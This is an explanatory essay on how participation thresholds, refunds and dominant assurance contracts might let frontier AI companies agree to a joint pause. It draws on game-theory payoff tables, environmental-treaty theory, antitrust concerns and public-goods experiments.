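# Participation thresholds and assurance contracts as conditions for AI restraint

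## Why promises to stop only if rivals stop can stall

A participation threshold is the number or share of parties that must join an agreement before it binds any of them. An assurance contract is an agreement with such a threshold, and its signers lose nothing if too few parties join. Diplomats have long used thresholds in treaties, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The idea became relevant to artificial intelligence in 2026, when people at the leading AI companies began to say openly that development might have to slow and that no company could slow down alone.

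Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so compute is a rough gauge of who can compete to build the most capable systems. A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify. How far behind a company can fall and still be "near" is disputed, and this dispute becomes serious once an agreement has to name its members.

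### The circular pledge

Suppose company A promises to stop only after company B has stopped, and B promises the same about A. For both to stop and keep their promises, each would have to stop after the other, which is impossible. They can both keep their promises only if neither ever stops.

A looser promise, "I will stop if you are stopping too", helps a little, because it lets both companies stop on the same day. But both carrying on fits the promises just as well, and that is what the companies are already doing. Outsiders also cannot tell from the companies' conduct which promises are sincere, because a company that wants to stop and one that never would behave identically while the rival keeps going. A critic at Tech Trenches made this complaint in *Same Song, New Ticker* about the conditional pledge Anthropic issued in June 2026, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because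 one of them never will".

The rival's conduct can then become a reason to continue. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which opposed a halt to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by pointing to Alibaba's roadmap towards it, backed by over 53 billion dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). His other reasons include the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely.

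In a 2023 open letter, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the labs' doubt that others would follow. That is plausible, but the labs would also have kept training if they had not wanted even a joint pause.

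Companies do sometimes slow down alone, by small amounts. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported one such delay in November 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and nobody outside the company can check the original or the new start date. There is also an argument that a leader who slows first would lose less of its lead than people assume. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If the leader slows, the followers have less to learn from. This argument applies much more to the American lead over China than to the race between two American companies that are nearly level.

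### Two games that look alike

A company may refuse to stop first for either of two reasons, which call for different remedies. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both reasons from one model. Two countries choose between developing AI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. One of them will reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks) first and win the larger prize. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

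This example uses illustrative numbers, not RAND's. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets 2, x is one quarter, and c is 1. Racing against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the temptation to race is 2. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
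| A races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets more by racing whether B holds back (7 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3), and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. The next case raises c to 3 and changes nothing else.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

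This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. If B holds back, A does best to hold back too. If B races, A does best to race, since the catastrophic risk is there anyway and racing improves A's odds of winning. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Restraint is the better outcome, and it requires only that each side trust the other to hold back. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x) times the gap between the prizes exceeds c, and an assurance game when it is less than c.

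People often confuse the two games because slowing alone is the worst outcome in both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* supports its headline by noting that everyone may be safer slowing together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat, but that is equally true in the second table. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped. A company that says "we would stop if they did" is claiming to be in the second table. But *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic essay that contains the company's June pledge, also describes an incentive that belongs to the first table, calling the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

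Which table is right depends on how bad and how likely people think a catastrophe would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, W to winning, and −D to catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is p, building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This turns negative, and the game becomes an assurance game, once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is ninety-nine times W. The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in the formula, because in the essay, if both sides hold back, nobody builds. It does appear in RAND's model, where holding back means a slower race that somebody still wins. So the same two rivals may face different games depending on whether they agree to halt or to go more carefully.

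Decisions also depend on the payoffs that leaders perceive. One reader of the essay objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning far more than any calculation of national interest would suggest. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most persistent when the rivals are nearly level. They think a stable halt is possible only under a narrow range of conditions at present, but that this range is growing as fear of losing control spreads.

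Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a similar split without assuming any agreement. Two profit-seeking firms choose their speeds continuously while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms start level with safety research, keeping pace with it is at least as profitable as racing forever when the effective hazard (roughly, the rate at which disaster threatens a pair of racing firms) is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance together at full speed, so the expression is the growth they give up by pacing. Of these two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium at low hazard, only pacing is at high hazard, and both are in between. An agreement that simply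 gets everyone to switch at once could help most in the middle range.

In a third case, such an agreement offers rivals nothing. The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) pays each player 2 per round when both develop unsafely and 1 when both develop safely. Game theorists call this a deadlock because both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual safety. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome over the whole game only when the researchers add a risk of final ruin above about 13%. Rivals who believe they are in a deadlock will not sign an agreement, however well it is designed.

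### What a threshold changes

In the circular pledge, A's stopping waits for B's stopping. A threshold makes it wait for signatures instead, and signing is not yet stopping. The order of events becomes:

1. Each party signs a text that obliges it to nothing for the time being.
2. Somebody counts the signatures.
3. On the day the count reaches the required level, the agreement binds every signer at once. For a treaty, this moment is its entry into force.

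Nobody has to stop work first, because the first step is only to sign a conditional pledge, which requires almost no sacrifice. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one for individual staff: once at least N employees from each frontier lab have signed, all signers stop work on advancing AI for at least K months. If even one lab has only N − 1 signatures, the pledge does not take effect and everybody keeps working.

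Go back to the tables and require both signatures. In the assurance game, a refusal leaves A with 3 and a signature gives it 6 if B signs as well. If B does not sign, A's signature changes nothing. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing. The same holds in the prisoner's dilemma, where the choice is between 5 and 6. A threshold can thus bring both parties to the table in either game, provided that it needs both of them. (With many parties and a threshold below the total, some may prefer to stay outside and let others do the restraining.)

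The two games differ once both sides have stopped. In the assurance game, a signer that knows the other has stopped gains nothing by restarting, since 5 is less than 6. The threshold is enough, as long as each side can check that the other has stopped. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* says such a treaty needs no enforcement, "strictly speaking". In the prisoner's dilemma, a signer that secretly restarts gets 7 instead of 6, so the agreement also needs a penalty. With the numbers above, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed 1.

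When rivals deal with each other repeatedly, the threat that everyone will resume racing can deter cheating without a court. Abraham and colleagues work out the conditions under which this holds for AI. The threat weakens as the decisive breakthrough gets closer, because after it there are no more rounds in which to punish anyone. It also fails if cheating goes undetected.

Even so, some rivals have little reason to sign. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation in which the leader is frightened enough to pause whatever happens, while the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking. The laggard would benefit from the leader's pause without pausing itself, so a threshold gives it no reason to join.

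Signing an agreement may also create legal risk. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) would also prove that an agreement existed. A company that decides for itself under public pressure runs little of this risk. American companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their promises loose, in addition to any strategic one.

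### Five things a condition must settle

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". For a condition on joining, that needs a finer breakdown. Anyone drafting one has to settle five things:

1. Who counts. The parties might be companies, states or individual employees, and a phrase such as "at or near the frontier" leaves the border open. A condition that names one particular rival makes that rival a pivotal party, one without which the agreement can never start, and so hands it a veto.
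2. How much is enough. The level can be a number of parties or a share of something, such as compute. If everyone must join, everyone has a veto; if few must, the signers may find themselves bound while strong competitors race on outside.
3. Who keeps the register. Someone whom all the parties trust has to record who has joined and announce the day on which the count is complete. Otherwise a reluctant signer can dispute that the day has come.
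4. What happens at the trigger. Signers need to know what they must stop, how soon, for how long and what would release them.
5. Who checks. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can keep new capabilities hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder pacing is to sustain.

If any one of these is left open, the parties can end up back in the circular pledge, each waiting for the others to interpret the gap. The sentence proposed for lab employees covers the first, second and fourth (staff of each frontier lab, N from each, K months away) and would need companion rules for the rest. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) call on all frontier labs to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework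 that third parties can verify. Their proposal covers who should join and, in outline, who checks, but leaves the required level, the register and the restraint itself to the negotiation.

### Conditions on participation and conditions on danger

The commitments described so far depend on enough parties joining. Many AI safety policies instead contain commitments triggered by a model reaching some dangerous capability. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, calls these "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until it does. The primer's example is a model that can talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

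A danger condition is not circular, because it depends on the developer's own model and a single company can meet it. But the first company to reach the danger line must stop while its rivals keep running, which is the worst cell in both tables. Somebody must also detect the dangerous capability, and the primer warns that a model may look harmless in testing and show the capability later, when users prompt it differently or give it more tools.

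An agreement can combine a participation threshold with a test for dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails such a test pauses work on it, other developers are notified and pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet agreed safety standards. If a participation threshold were added to this scheme, the threshold would determine whether the rules bind anyone, and the test results would determine when the signers must stop. Developers could then sign, and the agreement could take effect, before any model had failed a test and anyone had to give up training.

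## What theory says about assurance contracts and participation thresholds

The theory of assurance contracts grew out of shared projects such as dikes, bridges and streetlights. Economists call these public goods because everyone nearby benefits from them, including people who paid nothing. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), the economist Alexander Tabarrok recalls that Paul Samuelson was pessimistic about public goods in 1954 because each person does better by understating what the good is worth. A pause in AI development would also be a public good if it made everyone safer, including a company that kept training.

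The philosopher David Schmidtz stressed that people hold back for two separate reasons. Some hope to benefit without paying, which is the free-rider problem. Others would pay but fear that too few people will join them, which is the assurance problem. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, credits this distinction to Amartya Sen in 1967 and names E. R. Brubaker, in 1975, as an early advocate of assurance contracts. Schmidtz (1988) used the distinction in a political argument in his doctoral dissertation, *Public goods and the justification of political authority*. He claimed that with a suitable contract people might voluntarily give much more than conventional theory predicts, which weakens a standard argument for state coercion.

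Schmidtz's 1991 book, *The Limits of Government*, contains an assurance contract, which Garrett quotes in a review, *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*. The contract binds a signer only if the rest of the group agrees to contribute enough for the project to return more than that signer's cost. Another reviewer, Klosko (1992), called it a money-back guarantee. Schmidtz recognised that it removes the fear of wasting money but not the temptation to free-ride. To address free-riding, he suggested confining some of the benefits to contributors or making the whole contract depend on everyone signing.

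### Five labs and a refund

Suppose five equal labs are deciding whether to pause. A lab that pauses loses 10. If at least four labs pause, each of the five gains 25, including any that did not pause. If fewer than four pause, no lab gains anything.

The table gives one lab's payoff, depending on what the other four do. In the last column, the lab signs an assurance contract under which no lab has to pause until four have signed.

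| Other labs that pause (or sign) | Stay out | Pause without a contract | Sign, threshold four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 15 |

The contract changes a single entry, the −10. A lab can no longer pause for nothing, so the assurance problem has gone.

The bottom row shows the free-rider problem. When the other four labs have signed, the fifth gets 25 by staying out and 15 by signing. The top row shows a less obvious problem. If no other lab signs, a lone signature achieves nothing, so no lab has a reason to sign. Nobody signing is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no lab can gain by changing only its own choice. The same is true when only one or two labs sign. Of the 32 possible combinations of signing and refusing, 21 are equilibria, and in 16 of those the agreement never starts.

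### Are the failures realistic?

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, argued that sensible people would avoid these failures. In their model, a group wants a streetlight. Each person offers any sum they like, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and returns the money otherwise. Their theorem covers equilibria in which no one chooses an option when another would never do worse and would sometimes do better, and in which each person's choice would still make sense if others occasionally made mistakes. When the light is worth more to the group than it costs, the group gets it in every such equilibrium, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them.

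Their two-person example shows how the tests work. The light costs 1 and each person values it at 0.6. Both offering nothing is an equilibrium, since neither would pay the full cost alone. But neither person gains by offering 0.6 or more, so each can expect the other to offer less than 0.6. An offer of 0.4 or less could then never cover the rest of the cost, so each does better to offer more than 0.4. This rules out the equilibria in which the light goes unfunded.

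Mistaken signatures also undermine the outcomes in the five-lab game where the agreement fails. If every other lab has a tiny chance of signing by mistake, three mistaken signatures are much more likely than four. When three others sign, a lab gets 15 by signing and nothing by refusing, so it should sign in case three others do.

This result assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman themselves call this a very strong assumption, though they show that a little uncertainty does no great harm when there is only one streetlight. The result also assumes that signing is free. Tabarrok adds a small cost of agreeing to contribute, such as the walk to the town hall, and anyone who expects the others to refuse then strictly prefers to refuse as well. For AI companies, the antitrust risk of a joint pause is such a cost.

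The good must also be all or nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman consider a second streetlight, with two people who each value the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so the pair should buy both. But one of them must pay at least 1 of the 2.3, and that person can pay 1 less and lose only the second light, worth 0.7 to them. No equilibrium of the simple scheme therefore delivers both lights. The remedy is to collect in rounds, one light at a time, and to stop for good at the first round that falls short. An agreement on how far to slow down is closer to the two-light case. If a lab can relax its restraint slightly and lose only a little of the benefit, the threshold doesn't deter it from doing so, so the obligation needs sharp steps.

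### Requiring every lab to sign

Now raise the threshold to five. The last column of the next table belongs to the bonus, which comes later.

| Other labs that sign | Refuse | Sign, threshold five | Sign, threshold five, failure bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

If an agreement takes effect only when every lab signs, no lab can free-ride, because a lab that refuses stops the agreement and gets nothing. As with two rivals, signing is then never worse than refusing. This is Schmidtz's unanimity clause. Tabarrok gives the example of a town that needs a dike. If the others build it, a free-rider gets 950 and a contributor gets 900. Once the mayor announces that work will start only if every inhabitant agrees, anyone who refuses gets nothing.

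The contract can still fail in equilibrium, and there are now more ways for it to fail. Of the 27 equilibria, 26 have three signatures or fewer. Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria for a group of 25, though his count wrongly includes the 25 cases with a single holdout, who would gain by joining. Suppose signing costs a lab 0.5 in legal fees and risk. Signing is then worthwhile only if the chance that all four others sign is at least one in thirty. If the lab thinks the others decide independently and are equally likely to sign, that likelihood must be at least 43%. A lab that thinks the chance is lower refuses, and the contract fails, as other pessimistic labs expected.

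The second drawback of unanimity is that any one lab can veto the pause. Suppose one lab values the pause at 8 instead of 25. Pausing would leave it with −2, so it refuses, and the other four lose 15 each. Schmidtz called people like this honest holdouts, since they really do value the good less than the contribution asked of them. With a threshold of four, the other labs could pause without this one. If each lab independently has a one-in-ten chance of being a holdout, all five will be willing 59% of the time and at least four will be willing 92% of the time.

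A lab that wants the pause can also use its veto to bargain. Klosko objected that requiring unanimity gives any single member "enormous strategic leverage". In the example, the last lab to sign could ask the other four for anything up to 60, their combined gain. The payoff table leaves out this bargaining because it assumes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### Paying signers when the agreement fails

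Tabarrok removed the failures without relying on slips. His dominant assurance contract adds a bonus for signers if too few people sign. A sponsor offers the contract to N people. If fewer than K accept, the sponsor pays each accepter F. If K or more accept, each accepter pays the sponsor S, and the sponsor produces a good worth V to each of the N people.

With a threshold of five and a bonus of 1, the last column of the table is higher than the refusal column in every row, so signing is strictly best whatever a lab believes about the others. Even a lab that expects the contract to fail should sign to collect the 1, so expecting failure no longer causes it. The bonus can be small, but it has to exceed any cost of signing. In equilibrium everyone signs and nobody collects the bonus. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a promise to repay depositors in full, which prevents the bank run that would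 make the promise expensive.

This strong result holds only if the threshold is everyone. With a lower threshold of K people, the bonus still rules out the case where nobody signs, but exactly K people accept and the rest free-ride. Popular accounts can obscure this difference. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok describes a donor who gains 20 dollars by paying 80 for a good worth 100. This reasoning works because the good will not be produced without that donation.

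In the five-lab case with a threshold of four and a bonus of 1, four labs sign and the fifth gets 25 without signing. The theory does not determine which lab stays out, and every lab wants to be the one that does. If they cannot agree on who it will be, each might sign with some probability. The only probability that leaves every lab indifferent between signing and refusing is about 86%, and the agreement then fails about 15% of the time.

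The sponsor also has to offer a larger bonus when it does not know how much each party values the good. In the earlier example, each of the five labs has a one-in-ten chance of being a holdout, and the threshold is four. If a willing lab expects the other willing labs to sign, there is a 66% chance that all four others sign, in which case it does better by staying out. On average, refusing is worth 16.4 to it, while signing is worth 14.2 plus the bonus in the 5% of cases where the agreement fails. To make signing worthwhile, the bonus would have to be about 42, more than four times the cost of pausing. With a threshold of five, a bonus of 1 is still enough to make every willing lab sign, but a single holdout makes the agreement fail.

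Tabarrok gets a similar, more general result. He assumes that valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the sponsor doesn't know them, and, for simplicity, that the good costs nothing to make. A profit-seeking sponsor then sets the threshold at about half the group and succeeds half the time. In a large group, the bonus is roughly as big as the contribution. The outcome is much better when valuations are close together. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, since it is hard to find many people who all value the good above some floor. A sponsor could ask five labs about their valuations more easily than a whole town, but the labs have more reason to lie about how much a pause is worth to them.

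A threshold below full participation avoids free-riders in one case, when the sponsor can exclude non-signers from the good. Tabarrok shows that accepting is then best at any threshold. But nobody can exclude a company from a lower risk of catastrophe. Signers might share other benefits among themselves, such as safety research or access to customers, but in the example these would have to be worth more than 10 to the fifth lab, the full cost of its pause.

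### Labs of unequal size

Real labs differ in size, so counting signers can mislead. Suppose the five labs hold 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent of the group's compute (invented figures), and the agreement takes effect when signers hold 80 percent. A lab is pivotal if the others cannot reach the threshold without it. The 40 percent and 25 percent labs are both pivotal, because the others would hold only 60 percent without the first and 75 percent without the second. The 20 percent lab is not pivotal, because the others would still hold exactly 80 percent.

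Two groups reach the threshold with no member to spare: the 40%, 25% and 20% labs, which total 85%, and the 40%, 25%, 10% and 5% labs, which total 80%. The 20% lab and the two smallest labs together can replace each other, but no group reaches the threshold without both of the largest labs.

In general, a lab is pivotal if its share is larger than 100 minus the threshold. That difference is also the most compute that can stay outside the agreement once it starts. The table applies this to the five labs.

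| Threshold (% of compute) | Labs with a veto | Most compute that can stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | none | 40% |
| 75 | the 40% lab | 25% |
| 80 | the 40% and 25% labs | 20% |
| 90 | all but the two smallest | 10% |
| 95 | all but the smallest | 5% |
| 100 | all five | 0% |

No threshold avoids both problems. At 60 percent, no lab has a veto, but the largest could stay outside, and the four smaller ones would presumably refuse to sign without it. At 95 percent, the lab with a 10 percent share can block the agreement. Small measurement errors also matter when a lab's share is near the level that gives it a veto. If an auditor measured the third lab's share as 21 percent instead of 20, that lab would gain a veto over an agreement with an 80 percent threshold.

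A lab's size also affects its incentives. A pivotal lab that would gain from the pause has no reason to try to free ride, since there can be no pause without it. Replaceable labs do have a reason, and each will hope that another of them completes the total. But a pivotal lab may not want the pause at all, or may demand a lot in return for joining. An 80 percent threshold therefore works well if the two largest labs want the pause and badly if either holds out.

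*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) reports a survey of delegates to international climate talks, in which small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements. Judging from the table, one possible reason is that a small party has a veto only when the threshold is very high.

### Treaties without a court

Tabarrok assumes that a court will enforce the contract. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts instead from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so every member must find the treaty worth keeping. A later paper that builds on Barrett's assumptions, *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, defines a stable agreement as one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

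Barrett used two models. In one, the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders are determined jointly. In the other, countries interact indefinitely and can threaten cheats only with punishments that they would not later agree to drop. In both, treaties can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

A variant of the five-lab game, much simpler than Barrett's models, shows why membership stays small. Each lab that pauses now adds 6.25 to the payoff of all five labs, so four pausing labs still produce 25. There is no threshold, and members pause whenever that makes them better off as a group. A single lab would not pause, since it would lose 10 and gain only 6.25. Two labs would, and each would gain 2.5. With three members, each would get 8.75, but if one left, the other two would still pause and the lab that left would get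 12.5. So only two of the five labs pause, although each lab would get 21.25 if all of them did.

If the agreement adds a clause under which nobody has to pause unless all five labs sign, a lab that leaves gets nothing, because the others stop pausing too. Leaving becomes a loss instead of a gain, so everyone signs. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) accordingly classes the minimum participation rules in treaties as provision-point mechanisms, economists' term for schemes, like Bagnoli and Lipman's, that must reach a fixed target.

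It is less clear why countries that would rather free-ride would agree to such a clause. A working paper by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, addresses this question with a three-stage game in which countries set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, then choose their policies. The published version (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) finds that the countries form a partial coalition, sustained by a binding threshold. A country may accept the rule without intending to sign, because the rule keeps other countries in the coalition.

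In the variant game, a threshold of four gives the members 15 each and the outsider 25, for a total of 85. A threshold of five gives every lab 21.25, for a total of 106.25, so five is better for the group. A lab that is confident of being the outsider will still argue for four. In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015) model unequal countries choosing the rule. They likewise conclude that requiring everyone to join would be efficient, though countries that choose strategically may settle on a lower threshold.

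Agreements are harder to reach in *Participation Incentives and the Design of Voluntary Agreements*, which models firms that jointly cut pollution. No voluntary agreement emerges when every firm benefits fully from the signers' cuts. When outsiders get only part of the benefit, an agreement still requires a regulator to impose a minimum participation rule. The five labs above did better because the example assumed they could bind themselves to a threshold. If AI companies cannot do that, the paper implies that a government would have to set the threshold, and that this would help only if the signers kept some of the benefit to themselves.

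### Strict terms or wide membership

Barrett's first model treats membership and terms as one decision, and in practice negotiators trade one against the other. If one lab in the original game values the pause at only 8, the other four can pause without it. They get 15 each and the holdout gets 8, for a total of 68. Alternatively, all five could adopt a milder measure that costs each lab 3 and is worth 12 to each of the four keen labs and 4 to the reluctant one. Everyone would sign, but the total would be only 37.

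The strict agreement is better if four labs are enough. If the fifth lab would spoil the pause by racing, the strict agreement is worthless without that lab, and the mild one is the best available. So the choice between a strict agreement and a wide one depends on how much danger one lab outside the agreement can create by itself, and how quickly it can catch up while the others wait.

Finus (2004) judges that most actual environmental agreements are at best third-best solutions. *Flexible Integration* calls insisting that everyone move together an extreme response to free-riding, and considers rules on mandatory or minimum participation generally better. For AI, that would favour a threshold high enough to bring in the labs that could undo the restraint, without waiting for the rest.

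### Would the signers really walk away?

A threshold gives a holdout a reason to sign only if the others will abandon the agreement when too few sign. Garrett raised this objection to Schmidtz's unanimity clause. If the organiser can offer a second contract that leaves out the holdouts, someone who wants the project can pretend to be a holdout the first time and free-ride on the second attempt.

The five labs face this problem. If the threshold is five and only four sign, those four would get 15 each by pausing anyway and nothing by giving up. They will be strongly tempted to lower the threshold to four, and the fifth lab knows it. If it thinks the chance of this is above 60%, it should refuse to sign, because a 60% chance of 25 is already worth the 15 it would get by signing. The failure bonus doesn't help, since 1 is small beside the 10 that the lab hopes to gain by staying out.

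In the original game, the unravelling stops at four, because three labs would gain nothing by pausing and so would carry out their threat to walk away. In the variant game, where each pausing lab adds a little, the threshold can fall one lab at a time from five to two, the number that would have paused without any clause. The threat to abandon the agreement when the threshold is missed is credible only if the remaining signers would be worse off going ahead without the missing lab. In the unequal group, that might well be true if the 40% lab is missing, but it surely isn't if the 5% lab is, even if the agreement requires unanimity.

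Garrett thought the problem could be solved in some cases. The organiser might bind itself to a single offer, or delay and social pressure might discourage a would-be free-rider from waiting. Delay could matter a good deal in a race, because if the signers would need a long time to negotiate a second agreement while the danger grows, a refuser also risks its own safety. But the same danger makes it harder for the signers to walk away.

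### Who would pay the bonus

In Tabarrok's model, the sponsor has a motive to offer the contract because it collects S from everyone and keeps the profit. A lab that pauses loses 10 in progress and sales, but nobody receives that 10, so a sponsor would have no revenue to fund the promise. A government or a philanthropist would have to offer it. The labs could build up the fund themselves, but each would prefer that the others pay into it, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

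The most a sponsor could owe depends on the threshold. With a threshold of five and a bonus of 1 per signer, the maximum is 4, which the sponsor owes if one AI lab is a true holdout and the other four sign. In theory the sponsor would owe nothing, but the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok, reports that in practice sponsors pay out about a third of the time. Laboratory tests of the scheme give some idea why.

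A large bonus can give the labs a reason to collude. When nobody knew who the holdouts were, a threshold of four required a bonus of 42 per signatory. If three labs sign and two refuse, the sponsor owes 126. A successful pause is worth only 85 to the five labs together, so they would do better to stage a failure and share the money. To prevent this, a sponsor would need to forbid side deals between the labs and be able to detect them.

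### Enforcing a pause

A refund is easy to enforce because someone holds the money and can give it back. Tabarrok assumes the sponsor will pay the bonus too, for the same reason lotteries pay prizes after selling the tickets. Once an agreement to pause takes effect, however, the threshold no longer helps, and every signer still has to do what it promised month after month.

Suppose all five labs have signed and paused, and one secretly resumes. The other four are enough to secure the gain, so the cheat gets 25 instead of 15. The threshold of five, which prevents free-riding at the signing stage, doesn't prevent it afterward.

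The parties could threaten to end the agreement if they catch a cheat. They could do this with a lapse clause, which ends or suspends the obligations if participation later falls below the threshold. If the threat is credible and the cheat would lose the whole 25, a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But the four honest labs would each give up 15 to punish the cheat, so they would be tempted to carry on with restraint, as they were when the fifth lab refused to sign.

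With exactly four members, cheating no longer pays, as long as the gain requires four labs. A member that resumes leaves only three pausing, so the gain is lost and it gets nothing instead of 15. The four-member agreement therefore enforces itself, even with a free-rider outside it, while the larger one does not. If the benefit instead grows gradually with each lab that pauses, as in the variant game, the four-member agreement no longer enforces itself, because a member gets 18.75 by cheating and 15 by keeping its word.

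In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) concluded that a new climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do both, though he warned that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. States that apply them also lose trade. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be withholding chips or market access, which would also hurt some suppliers.

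No one can refund labs for a pause that collapses halfway. Suppose a pause is meant to last ten months, each lab loses 1 unit of value for every month it pauses, and the benefit comes only if the pause runs to the end. If the agreement breaks down after six months, each lab that complied has lost 6 units for no benefit, while a lab that cheated from the first day has lost nothing and is six months ahead.

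## Laboratory and field experiments with refunds, bonuses and thresholds

In theory, a contract with a refund can succeed or fail, depending on what each party expects the others to do. To see which happens in practice, economists run public-goods games, usually with students and real money. Each player can pay into a shared project. If the project has a funding target and players get their money back when it is missed, the game is a small assurance contract.

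### Refunds without bonuses

*The Private Provision of Public Goods* (Rose, Clark and colleagues, 1999) reviews earlier games of this type and reports that players free-ride much less when a project has a target than when each contribution just adds a little to the common benefit. The evidence on refunds is more mixed. In 1986, Dawes and colleagues let players give a fixed sum or nothing, and a refund made no significant difference to how many gave. Rapoport and Eshed-Levy offered the same kind of choice in 1989 and found that players were more likely to give, and projects more likely to succeed, when there was a refund. In the same year, Schmidtz, the philosopher who suggested the unanimity clause, ran an experiment with Isaac and Walker in which players could give any amount. Players gave significantly more when they had a refund.

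Mixed results are roughly what one would expect, since a refund solves the assurance problem but leaves the free-rider problem.

Rose and colleagues then ran their own test in an economics class of 100 students. Each student received $5 and could spend $3 of it to join a group investment. If at least 40 students joined, everyone in the class received a return, whether or not they had joined. If fewer joined, the joiners got their $3 back. The returns ranged from $0.50 to $5.50, and students knew only their own. Forty-seven joined, so the investment went ahead.

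Students with higher returns were more likely to join, but some joined although their return was less than the $3 fee, and some with a return well above $3 stayed out. Hardly anyone thought their own choice would decide the outcome. Students who said they cared about the group's earnings as well as their own joined more often, and Rose and colleagues suspect that many of them enjoyed contributing, which economists call a warm glow. *Green Electricity Markets as Mechanisms of Public-Goods Provision* (2017) concludes that only a warm glow can explain why so many households join all-or-nothing schemes for green electricity. Employees who sign a pledge to stop work on AI may feel something similar, but it would be unwise to count on it in a company that answers to its investors. The class also made only one decision, as one group, so its success is weak evidence of how often such groups succeed.

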